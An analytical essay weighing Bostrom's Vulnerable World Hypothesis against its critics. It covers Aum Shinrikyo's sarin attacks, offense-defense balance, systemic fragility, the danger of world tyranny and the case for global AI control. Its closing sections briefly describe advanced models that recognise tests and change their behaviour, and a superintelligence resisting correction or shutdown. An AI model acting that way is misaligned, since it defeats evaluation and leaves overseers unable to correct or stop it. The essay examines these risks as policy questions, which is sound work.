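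Aum did better with nerve gas. The plant it built to make sarin by the tonne never worked properly, but its chemists could make smaller amounts. In 1994 Aum released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, the group hurriedly made an impure batch. Five members carried it onto Tokyo trains in plastic bags, which they pierced with sharpened umbrellas. The attack killed at least 13 people, and thousands sought treatment. Purer sarin and a better way of spreading it could have killed many more.

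Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned Aum members for a 2011 study that Bostrom cites. They found that the cult's chemical programme had been more capable than its attacks suggested, and that repeated accidents had not deterred the cult. They compared living with such groups to Russian roulette, in which several empty chambers are little evidence that the next one is empty. The comparison is a fair warning against taking comfort from Aum's failures. Still, Aum was a rich organisation with trained scientists, and after years of work on these weapons it had killed fewer people than a single gunman did in Las Vegas in 2017.

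The study also found that police pressure badly disrupted Aum's work, although it did not deter the cult. The police could have applied that pressure much sooner. In 1989 members murdered a lawyer who was investigating the cult, along with his wife and baby, and left an Aum badge in the family's home. By late 1994 the authorities had found traces of sarin production near one of its compounds. They hesitated partly because Aum was a registered religious organisation. Aum is therefore good evidence that undeterrable groups exist, but not that ordinary law cannot stop them. Bostrom could reply that a lone attacker with an easier technology would need no compound, staff or suspicious purchases. That is true, but Aum is then no longer an example of the problem, and the argument depends on whether such a technology will exist.

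### Halving the residual

If a few thousand people are the problem, one might try to reduce their number. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, but this estimate depends on how many attackers one assumes are needed to cause devastation.

Suppose this number lies between 1 and 100,000, each tenfold range is equally likely, and 100,000 people are willing. Halving the number of willing people then removes about 6 per cent of the risk, which is within his range. Other assumptions give very different results.

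| Assumption | Share of the risk that halving removes |
|---|---|
| Number needed uncertain over five tenfold ranges | 6% |
| Number needed uncertain over one tenfold range | 30% |
| Every number up to the size of the residual equally likely | 50% |
| One success is enough, and 8 are expected | 2% |
| One success is enough, and 0.08 are expected | 49% |

Removing half of the willing and capable attackers cuts the risk by nearly half when they are scarce, but hardly reduces it when they are plentiful. Bostrom's argument holds for Type-1 vulnerabilities because he defines them as cases where devastation is already extremely likely. But a government deciding whether to spend money on preventing radicalisation does not know whether the next dangerous technology will be of that kind, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the policy because of the 5 to 10 per cent figure.

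Bostrom makes an exception for the first few years of a technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Screening those specialists could make a real difference and allow time for other measures. Since the anthrax letters, the United States has more closely vetted people who handle dangerous pathogens. Bostrom points out that an attacker can look for a country with laxer rules, and that such rules focus on samples of microbes even though information is increasingly the greater worry.

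### Where the attackers come from

Ćirković complains that people treat the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group, when its membership changes all the time, as the membership of the richest 1 per cent does. He asks instead what experiences lead people to join it, and argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the character in Liu Cixin's novel.

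Ćirković does not count any real attackers, and the cases above don't fit his claim very well. Aum developed in a democracy, and Ivins lived in one. Even in the novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Ćirković could answer that he means totalitarian ideologies as well as governments, and that Aum, which confined and killed dissenting members, was a small totalitarian society. But nearly every apocalyptic cult would qualify under that definition. A better test would compare how often people who grew up under different kinds of government plot mass killings.

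Nielsen's warning that surveillance might create new attackers is more troubling for Bostrom, because it concerns one of the two remedies. Surveillance that stopped 90 per cent of attempts would achieve nothing if it also made attempts ten times as common. An increase that large seems unlikely, but a doubling would cancel the benefit of a system that stopped half of all attempts. Nielsen asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could avoid the problem by combining very strong guarantees of liberty with the ability to suppress catastrophic acts. He has not yet proposed a design, but he is encouraged that past surveillance agencies mostly worked with little outside oversight and seldom shared the work among bodies with different motives, since this leaves obvious improvements to try.

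### Looking into the urn

Ćirković's other proposal, a map of possible technologies, is meant to address dangerous inventions before anyone makes them. He finds it odd to wait for a threatening invention and then regulate its use when governments could steer research away from it. He suggests starting with "exploratory engineering", which asks what known physics would allow people to build, whether or not anyone can build it yet. He answers the objection that the task is hopelessly complex by recalling that the philosopher Auguste Comte wrongly declared that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of.

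The history of the atomic bomb shows both the promise of such a map and its limits. A committee of experts drawing one in 1933 would surely have consulted Rutherford, who thought nuclear energy was moonshine. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told people near the end of the Second World War that the bomb would never go off, and that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Yet H. G. Wells had described a nuclear war in a 1914 novel, and Ćirković points out that it inspired Szilard. At the time, though, it would have been hard to tell Wells's prediction from all the fictional weapons that never worked.

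False alarms would be a serious problem even for a very good map. If 500 million possible inventions included five black balls, a map that identified all five but wrongly flagged one harmless invention in a thousand would raise about 500,000 false alarms. Bostrom's objection to mapping is that assessing risks lowers them only if it leads to some other countermeasure, and can raise them by producing dangerous information. He accepts, though, that some cases, such as research on biological weapons, are obvious enough to act on without a map.

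### Is destruction getting easier?

In his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had not seen anyone produce a data series to support what many people in the technology industry say, that guns, germs, aircraft and computer hacking let individuals do ever more damage. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

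Kelly's claim is roughly right about deliberate killings so far. In 2003 a man used a carton of petrol to set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died. An arsonist in a crowded Roman theatre might have killed a similar number. The pilot who crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015 killed 149 others with a far more advanced machine. The comparison of costs is less reassuring, because someone who steals a weapon does not have to pay what it cost to build.

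Bostrom can reply that a black ball would not necessarily show up as a trend. Anyone plotting the power of explosives up to 1944 would have failed to predict the atomic bomb. Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity. One large American bomb cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. The obstacle to private nuclear weapons is therefore the difficulty of making plutonium or enriched uranium, not the cost of energy, and a discovery that removed this difficulty might come suddenly, without any earlier sign in the statistics.

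This reply is sound, but if a flat trend is no evidence against the hypothesis, a rising one is little evidence for it, and supporters have to argue from particular technologies. Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", which lawyers say about rules written with extreme cases in mind. He thinks policy based on unlikely catastrophes may go wrong in the same way, since other unlikely catastrophes are reasons for having less government. Bostrom agrees that these other catastrophes should be considered too, but he does not try to weigh the two sides against each other.

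### Inventing faster

Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote the essay on Enlightenment values discussed earlier, thinks the safest course is to keep science open and move faster. He assumes that every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, meaning a technology powerful and cheap enough to counter it. People who draw one ball at a time have an even chance of drawing a given black ball before its antidote. If they draw many at once, they may get both together. If the black ball still comes first, faster invention shortens the wait for the antidote.

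Drawing many balls at once helps only a little. In an urn of 100 balls with one black ball and one antidote, the chance of drawing the black ball before the antidote is 50 per cent when people draw one ball at a time and about 45 per cent when they draw ten at a time. With ten such pairs, the chance of drawing every antidote in time would rise from about 0.1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

The stronger part of the argument is that faster invention shortens the wait for an antidote. If the number of possible inventions is fixed, inventing them all twice as fast halves the time the world is exposed, but only if people can also use the antidote twice as fast. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. Regulators authorised it that December, and a year later most people in the poorest countries had still not received a dose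 of any Covid-19 vaccine.

Tabarrok also estimated how safe inventions must have been for civilisation to have lasted this long. With up to a billion inventions so far, he calculates, each batch of 100,000 would need about a 99.993 per cent chance of being safe for civilisation to have had an even chance of surviving. He then supposes that by 2200 people will make 3 billion inventions a year. At the same level of safety, civilisation would have about a 12 per cent chance of surviving that year. The real danger per invention could be far lower, since past survival only sets an upper limit on it, but on his figures past survival offers little reassurance when invention is speeding up.

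He has a stronger argument against letting governments choose which technologies to slow down. If they banned laser enrichment of uranium, firms that wanted it for power stations would obey, while a country that wanted it for bombs might carry on. A mistaken global ban could also suppress an antidote everywhere. Bostrom would answer that even a month's delay can matter when a technology is dangerous every month until a defence exists. He disagrees more deeply with the assumption that every black ball has an antidote. If some do not, inventing faster only makes the disaster happen sooner.

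### Does defence keep pace with attack?

Tabarrok supports his optimism with history. Between the 1970s and the early 2020s, computing became about ten million times cheaper, but hackers did not overwhelm the internet. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. Between 1400 and 2013, the share of the world's population killed in war varied enormously from year to year but showed no clear long-term trend.

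Tabarrok offers an explanation in *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*. Suppose $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would respond, because any protection that costs less than the carrier may be worth buying. The more valuable the target, the more kinds of protection its owner can afford, so a shift in favour of attack partly corrects itself.

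The navy owns the carrier, knows about the drones and can lose one ship without losing the war. Nobody owns the world's safety from pandemics in the same way, so each government has reason to spend less than the protection is worth to everyone. The mechanism also works only if the owner learns of the danger in time and somebody can make an affordable defence. A Type-1 vulnerability rules out the second condition.

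For a related reason, the historical figures are weak evidence. War deaths do not measure the advantage of attack over defence. Defenders had the advantage for much of the First World War, and the result was a long war with enormous casualties. Averages are also a poor guide to very rare events. If one biological attack in a thousand killed millions of people and the rest killed almost nobody, decades of records might show very few deaths.

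An advantage for attack may not always make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. As attack becomes easier, their welfare falls and then partly recovers. This result applies to states that weigh what they would lose by fighting, which an attacker who wants everyone dead does not do.

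Researchers could get better evidence by measuring the capabilities of small groups directly. They could record how many people and how much money and training it takes to produce a given weapon, and whether these amounts fall from decade to decade. They could count failed and interrupted plots along with successful ones, and compare the cost of each attack with the cost of stopping it everywhere. A steady fall in the skill needed to make a pathogen, with no matching fall in the cost of protection, would support Bostrom even if nobody had yet released one.

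None of this could settle the hypothesis in general. Nielsen points out that it concerns every technology people might ever invent, and that the danger of each depends on the others around it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building codes. Similarly, whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems of its potential hosts. The laws of physics alone therefore don't determine whether there are what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe. Societies can eliminate some of these recipes by changing themselves.

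### Collapse without a black ball

Civilisation might also fail without an attack or a single dangerous invention. *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim) suggests that white and grey balls, the inventions that are beneficial or only moderately harmful, could become dangerous as they accumulate, because new technologies depend on older ones and companies prefer efficient systems to ones with spare capacity. Manheim proposes that if this continues indefinitely, a shock big enough to cause complete collapse will eventually become almost certain.

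If a system needs all of its N parts, and part i has an independent probability Fᵢ of failing, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

If 100 parts each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 per cent. Manheim compares an old family farm, which needed a blacksmith and draft animals and could borrow from its neighbours, with a modern one that relies on satellites, specialised chips and distant servers. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan closed a pigment factory, carmakers discovered that all their metallic paint suppliers had been buying from it.

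Manheim argues that the breakdown of one system can lead to a collapse of civilisation only if three more things are true. People must be unable to go back to simpler methods, perhaps because they have scrapped the machines and the workers who understood them have retired. Failures must be rare enough for dangerous complexity to build up between them. And they must either spread from system to system or strike many at once. He notes that moderate spending on safety could make matters worse by preventing the small failures that would have revealed a larger weakness. Companies will also spend too little on safety, because the most a firm can lose is its own existence, however much its failure harms others.

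Events since have illustrated the mechanism but have not confirmed the prediction. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, but most organisations recovered within days. Connections can also spread relief, as when a region whose harvest has failed imports food. Manheim acknowledges that engineers have designed computer networks to be resilient, and that his hypothesis would be false if enough new technologies favoured robustness over efficiency.

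Preventive policing and changing people's motives would both be almost useless against this danger. Manheim recommends research on technologies that make systems more resilient, and thinks effective global governance would plausibly help. Bostrom could accept most of this, since many firms each adding a little fragility resemble the polluters in his Type-2b example. But the governance needed to make companies keep spare parts and alternative suppliers is much closer to building codes and banking rules than to a worldwide surveillance network, which would itself be another complex system that everything else depended on.

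## The dangers of a global authority

In 2000 the journalist Robert Wright asked readers which they would rather lose, "sovereignty over your freezer, or sovereignty over your life". He was defending international inspectors who might, on rare occasions, search somebody's freezer for anthrax. When the intrusion is this small, the proportionality premise looks obviously true. The economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes the passage in a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), calls it "best-case thinking". An authority with the power to search every freezer on earth can also do many other things. If it became a world tyranny, no other country would be left to defeat it or take in refugees. The tyranny could then last indefinitely because nothing would be left that could change it, a situation known as lock-in.

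### How tyrannies have ended

Totalitarian governments, which try to remake their subjects as well as rule them, killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan asks whether these governments fell because such regimes cannot last or because the world was lucky. He takes four ways rulers can lose power from George Orwell's *1984*: foreigners conquer them, the masses revolt, a discontented middle group grows strong, or the rulers lose the will to govern.

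Conquest ended totalitarian rule in Nazi Germany, while in the Soviet Union and China the rulers lost the will to continue it. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and Caplan observes that communist rule was very secure while they were starving millions of people. Their successors chose to be less brutal. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping largely returned farming to private hands, and Gorbachev's modest reforms led to the collapse of the Soviet system.

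Caplan thinks these successors lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could close its borders to keep its future leaders from making this comparison, but it would then miss new ideas and fall behind until its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk. The Tokugawa shoguns kept Japan almost closed for more than two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogunate fell fifteen years later. A totalitarian world state would avoid this dilemma because its future leaders would have no freer countries to compare it with, and no neighbour could overthrow it if it stagnated.

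North Korea weakens Caplan's claim that free neighbours undermine tyrannies. One family has ruled it since 1948, although a rich democracy lies just across the border. The family has also handed power to an heir twice, which shows that a tyranny can solve the problem of succession. A world state would still face revolts, ambitious generals and breakaway provinces. The online overview *Stable totalitarianism* lists resistance, war and failed succession among the things that have typically brought down totalitarian states. A tyranny without foreign rivals would probably last longer, but their absence alone would not make it permanent.

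One obvious danger is surveillance that prevents resistance. Caplan doubts that it would add much, since the later Soviet leaders kept a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks the main threat to such a regime is a secret sceptic who rises through the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could expose sceptics, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive for centuries. But ordinary surveillance can expose sceptics too. Gorbachev recalled in his memoirs that, the night before the party chose him as leader, he told his wife that the country could not go on living like this. They were walking in the garden, away from any hidden microphones. Under Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, he would have been wearing a microphone that could have recorded the conversation.

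### Losing the exit

The legal scholar Ilya Somin supports open borders and opposes world government for much the same reason. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that people have more control over their government when they choose where to live than when they vote. One vote almost never changes an election, so most voters have little reason to study what the government does. Someone who moves abroad gets the government they chose, so they have good reason to choose carefully. A world state would remove that choice, and voters would find its policies even harder to follow than those of their own country.

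Somin admits that a world state might let people move more freely between its regions. Many people would gain a lot from this, because rich countries now turn most would-be migrants away. But moving between regions would not help anyone trying to escape the world state itself. East Germany lost roughly 3 million people before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, whereas a world tyranny would not need a wall because people would have no other country to flee to.

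A world government that had the only nuclear weapons would also have nobody to fear. Somin suggests that it might destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others. Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad both used chemical weapons against their own people, even though they had some reason to fear foreign intervention.

Having too little government is also dangerous. A speaker in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complains that people notice the harm governments do but overlook the harm of having none. The speaker argues that the worst of Stalin's rule affected the average person less than the absence of government did in Somalia. That is debatable, given some 20 million Soviet deaths, and it leaves out the possibility of escape, since hundreds of thousands of Somalis fled to Kenya, which had a government.

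### Capture and shared mistakes

Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, but a faction might capture it later. Somin notes that fascist and communist movements seized power in Italy, Germany and Russia during crises, and that much of the world's population has little or no experience of democracy. A federal constitution like the one Deudney proposes might reduce this risk. But central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, and Somin says that constitutional limits tend to fail in emergencies.

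A global authority would exist to deal with emergencies. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority in a crisis. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the act became the basis for much of the later surveillance of the public. Fear of sudden nuclear war had already led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study in which natural disasters killed more people where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers controlled for the disaster's severity. This is suggestive, but incompetent governments might both use more emergency powers and handle disasters worse.

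Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, the chance of dictatorship is about 63 per cent, not 37 per cent as he says, which makes his point stronger. The 37 per cent is the chance that democracy survives the century (0.99 to the 100th power). But dictatorships also end. If each had a 5 per cent chance per year of giving way to democracy, the world state would spend about a sixth of its time under dictatorship in the long run. If that chance were 0.1 per cent, the share would be about 91 per cent. The risk of lock-in therefore depends on the chance of leaving dictatorship as well as the chance of entering it.

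Even well-meaning rulers could do enormous harm by making a mistake everywhere at once. Mao's Great Leap Forward starved about 30 million people. In 1961 China began buying wheat from Canada and Australia, which had not tried anything similar. A world government that made the same mistake would have had nobody to buy from. It might also have been slow to notice the famine because, as Caplan points out, people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news.

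In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries that a competent world government with the wrong goals might keep its residents content and prevent rivals from rising while humanity slowly dwindled to extinction. Separate governments may already share many of their mistakes. According to a passage quoted in the comments on his post *The World Forager Elite*, elites around the world talk until they reach a consensus, and authorities everywhere then come under pressure to follow it.

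Suppose ten regions each adopt a policy with a 5 per cent chance of ruining the region. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten are ruined is about one in ten trillion. If one authority chooses for all of them, the chance is 5 per cent. With a weakest-link danger, such as a pandemic virus, a single decision is safer because any region's mistake can ruin the others. This reasoning supports a common rule for laboratories that could start a pandemic, but counts against one for farming.

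### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity's future, and strong control would lower that to 2 per cent. Suppose control also carries a 10 per cent chance of a lasting tyranny that would destroy 80 per cent of the future's value. Control then saves an expected 8 per cent of that value by making catastrophe less likely, but loses an expected 8 per cent (10 per cent of 80 per cent) through the risk of tyranny. The two cancel out even before counting the expense of inspections and the loss of privacy.

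The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. Gains and losses are percentages of the future's value.

| Change to the example | Gain | Loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The chance of tyranny is 2% | 8 | 1.6 | +6.4 |
| The chance of tyranny is 25% | 8 | 20 | −12 |
| Control lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 6% | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| The chance of catastrophe is 40%, and control lowers it to 8% | 32 | 8 | +24 |
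| The catastrophe destroys only 30% of the future's value | 2.4 | 8 | −5.6 |
| The tyranny destroys only 20% of it | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| The tyranny is worse than extinction, a loss of 150% | 8 | 15 | −7 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, but civilisation might recover and lose little of its long-run value. At the other extreme, Caplan thinks an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

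He gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He would lower this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and raise it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. These figures conflict with his claim that a world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If a world government would bring a 25 per cent chance of such a tyranny, an overall chance of 5 per cent implies that the chance of a world government is at most 20 per cent. If he thinks a world government is more likely than not, his overall figure should be above 12.5 per cent.

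The calculation should also count only the *extra* risk of tyranny that control creates. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. He had argued that a country that made a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might use it to subjugate the rest. If the chance of lasting tyranny were already 6 per cent without control, control would add only 4 points in the original example and come out ahead by 4.8. Caplan replied that modern communications would make it very hard for any country to keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to subjugate the others.

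In the original example, control removes four-fifths of the danger and tyranny destroys four-fifths of the future's value, so the choice depends on whether catastrophe is more likely without control than tyranny is with it. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), in *A Case for Tyranny*, gives a reason to expect catastrophe without control to become more likely. He argues that nearly every technology that becomes more powerful for good also becomes more powerful for harm, so eventually one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. But he thinks people have often been too quick to call a problem intolerable, and that radical cures for poverty starved people while other countries gradually grew rich.

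Estimates of catastrophe are not much firmer than estimates of tyranny. Cremer and Kemp list scholars who put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six or at more than one in four, and another who put the chance of collapse or extinction at one in two. They warn that such numbers can make personal intuitions look objective. Caplan defends rough probabilities because they at least tell other people what someone believes. He is right, but a government could choose the row of the table that suited a decision it had already made and present the result as a calculation.

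### Acting in humanity's name

Somebody has to decide which of these risks humanity will take. In *Existential Security*, the political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) wanted governments to make the decision with all of humankind in mind. His "existential security" would protect humanity, whereas national security protects states and the newer idea of "human security" protects individuals. Sears thought the latter two were badly suited to dangers that could end civilisation, and that national security could make those dangers worse. For example, a country may build nuclear weapons for its own safety and leave everyone less safe.

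Sears drew on securitisation theory, which studies how people come to accept exceptional measures once someone has convinced them that something they value is in mortal danger. In his dissertation, described in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, he asked why governments so seldom take such measures to protect humanity. He studied the attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI. He concluded that no world body has the authority to act for humanity, and that the outcome therefore depends on the great powers, which fail to act when they fear one another more than the common danger.

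Hobson and Corry reply that existential security could extend the power of whoever defines it. Those who spoke for humanity or civilisation in the past often excluded people they called savages. A threat is usually direct and close, whereas a risk can be remote and uncertain, so a policy that treats every grave risk as an emergency might never end. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would pursue the interests of the strongest countries and call them the interests of humanity.

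Sears's conclusion strengthens this objection, because the great powers would be the ones to speak for humanity. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, saying that its weapons of mass destruction endangered the world, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Still, a danger can be real even when a powerful country exaggerates it for its own purposes, and letting every government judge for itself is also risky.

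Lewis-Jones argues that existential security can succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national interest. He favours "common security", in which rivals seek safety together instead of against one another. This would avoid imposing control on anyone, but it requires agreement among the great powers, which Sears found they seldom reach.

Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the harm that a response to danger may do, and they want ordinary citizens to help decide how much of it to accept. Citizens' assemblies would debate proposals for reducing catastrophic risks, and a wider public would have to approve them. Cremer and Kemp expect this to block extreme measures, since voters would bear the consequences and are often more cautious than their governments. But frightened democracies also approve extreme measures. The US Senate, for example, passed the Patriot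 Act by 98 votes to 1. A citizens' assembly might do better if the danger left it months to hear critics.

### States that refuse

A treaty gets its authority from the governments that sign it, so it gives them no obvious right to coerce one that refuses. Self-defence is a better argument for coercion, because a government that develops something able to kill everyone puts other people at risk without their consent. According to Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom argued that if a country decided to develop tiny robots able to destroy all life on earth, outside any international control, other countries would have to treat the decision as aggression and could act first.

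That argument is persuasive when the danger is nearly certain. But when experts disagree about whether the risk is 1 per cent or 20 per cent, a right to act first would in effect leave the decision to the most alarmed country able to attack, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it believed was meant for making nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and some historians think the bombing made Saddam Hussein pursue a bomb more seriously, in secret.

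The Council can authorise force against a country that has not consented, which is the closest there is to a legitimate way of imposing control. But each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. In another paper summarised in the memorial post, Sears examined eight leading states and found that only China, Russia and the United States had the capacity to threaten humanity's survival. All three are permanent members, so each can block the Council from authorising force against it.

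Countries have a stronger claim to enforce rules that they accept themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to build nuclear weapons. India called this discriminatory, never signed the treaty, and built nuclear weapons.

### A ban on one technology

A treaty limited to one technology would avoid many of these dangers. People could still move to another country, governments could still learn from one another's policies, and the inspectors would have no army to help them seize power. Suppose such a treaty lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent, a smaller reduction than strong control achieved in the original example, and carried a 1 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. It would gain 4 per cent of the future's value and lose 0.8 per cent, for a net gain of 3.2 per cent, whereas strong control only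 broke even.

Caplan thinks limited agencies may not stay limited. An environmental agency strong enough to achieve its goals worldwide would end up running much of each country's economic policy, and might grow into a political union. Somin adds that voters might not notice a world government that went by another name. He would rather rely on agreements among a few large powers. If the agreement would collapse when any one of them left, each would have good reason to do its share. That could work for greenhouse gases, since a few economies emit most of them, but not for a weakest-link danger in a country outside the agreement.

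The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without taking over any country's schools or taxes. But it has no armed forces of its own and could not make a great power disarm, so its record is weak evidence of how a stronger agency would behave.

This disagreement is sharpest over AI. Some opponents of strict controls argue that whoever controlled the world's supply of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, would hold enormous power and might make it permanent. They think this risk could well be greater than the danger the controls are meant to prevent. They also reject the comparison with nuclear materials. Inspectors can track uranium to a power station without watching the people who use the electricity, but AI chips have many legitimate uses, and these opponents know of no way to detect the dangerous ones without intruding on everyone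 else's privacy. Some of them would still accept export controls and rules requiring sellers to identify their customers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to research leading towards superintelligence, reply in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that governments already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons. They argue that banning one more line of research would add little to state power, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Their ban would also apply to governments, so no state could legally build the technology it denied to others.

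That last condition matters a great deal, because a government that could keep developing advanced AI while inspecting everyone else's computers would gain the monopoly that opponents fear. The inspectors gain much less if nobody may build it. The comparison with nuclear treaties is more doubtful. Cremer and Kemp describe how nuclear weapons brought the United States unprecedented military secrecy and gave the president sole power to launch them. But those changes came from having the weapons and fearing war, and a treaty that prevented a weapon from existing might avoid them.

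How intrusive a ban would be also depends on when it begins. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it need not be very invasive now, because the most advanced AI requires huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. They accept that a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, so they would restrict those improvements too. The ban would then cover more than "a single research program", since a few people can develop algorithms on a whiteboard. If the improvements continued anyway, governments would eventually have to choose between inspecting people's laptops and letting the ban fail.

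## Why AI is said to need global control

The amount of intrusion that a ban on AI research could justify depends on what the ban would prevent, and its supporters fear different things. Someone who says that AI is dangerous and cannot be regulated may be thinking of a terrorist who asks a chatbot how to make a virus, a war between the United States and China, or a machine that nobody can switch off. Bostrom's types of vulnerability help separate these arguments because the types differ in who would do the damage and why.

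| Danger from AI | Who would cause it | Why ordinary rules might fail | What control would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (Type-1) | A person or small group that wants mass death | Punishment does not deter them | Keep the capability away from anyone who might use it this way |
| War or a first strike (Type-2a) | A government that hopes for dominance or fears a rival's | Nobody can restrain a great power | Stop governments from building or using a decisive weapon |
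| Accumulating harm (Type-2b) | Many users and firms, each adding a little | Each gains by carrying on | Make every country apply common rules to ordinary uses |
| Hidden danger (Type-0) | A developer that believes its system is safe | Nobody sees a reason to stop | Hold back development until someone can show that it is safe |

AI could create a Type-1 vulnerability by giving skill to people who already have the motive. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 80 people in the world want mass death, 1 per cent of them have the skill to attempt it, and a tenth of attempts succeed. The chance of at least one success is about 8 per cent. If AI raised the skilled share to 10 per cent, the chance would be over 50 per cent. People do try to misuse AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including biological misuse, fraud and hacking, that the company,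 which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But a disrupted attempt does not show how close anyone came to a weapon, and a company cannot cut off someone who has downloaded another developer's model.

The Type-2a argument is about governments. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would make a first strike safe in much the way Bostrom imagined. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat even systems designed by a superintelligence. But a government that wrongly feared a first strike might still be quick to fire in a crisis. Inspectors can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so two governments might also disagree about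 which was stronger and both expect to win a war.

Type-2b harm would build up from ordinary use of AI, and nobody would have to intend harm or break a law. A company gains by replacing some of its staff with AI, and so do its competitors. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, warn that rapid mass unemployment could bring authoritarian movements to power, raise tension between countries, and increase the number of skilled people willing to commit atrocities. This argument is the furthest from Bostrom's threshold for devastation, since unemployment would have to halve world output for a decade, or lead to an enormous war, to reach it.

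A Type-0 danger would come from a system that its developers had tested and believed to be safe. Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced models can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour when they do. A good result would then be weak evidence of how the model will behave after testing.

### Losing control of a superintelligence

Many advocates of global control worry most about a superintelligence that escapes human control. Developers train a system by rewarding its behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so they may not discover which goal it has learned until circumstances change. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and impossible to achieve after a shutdown. A capable system could therefore have reason to resist correction even if its goal does not involve harming people. The alignment problem is the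 task of giving AI the goals its designers intend.

The danger from AI is partly Type-2a. It would be a Type-0 accident if nobody suspected it, but in 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Developers who take the risk seriously may still go ahead because they expect a less careful rival to do so, like the bomb designers in Bostrom's story who doubt their calculations but fear that Hitler will not wait.

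This combination changes what control has to do. A government can keep a nuclear weapon for decades without exploding it, so a treaty can allow the weapon and forbid its use. With superintelligence, completing the system may itself cause disaster, so a world authority would have to stop the work before completion, and before anyone could prove that it was dangerous. The authority would also have to restrain itself. If it took over every AI project, it would end the race, but it might then build a superintelligence that it wrongly believed to be safe, and nobody else could stop it.

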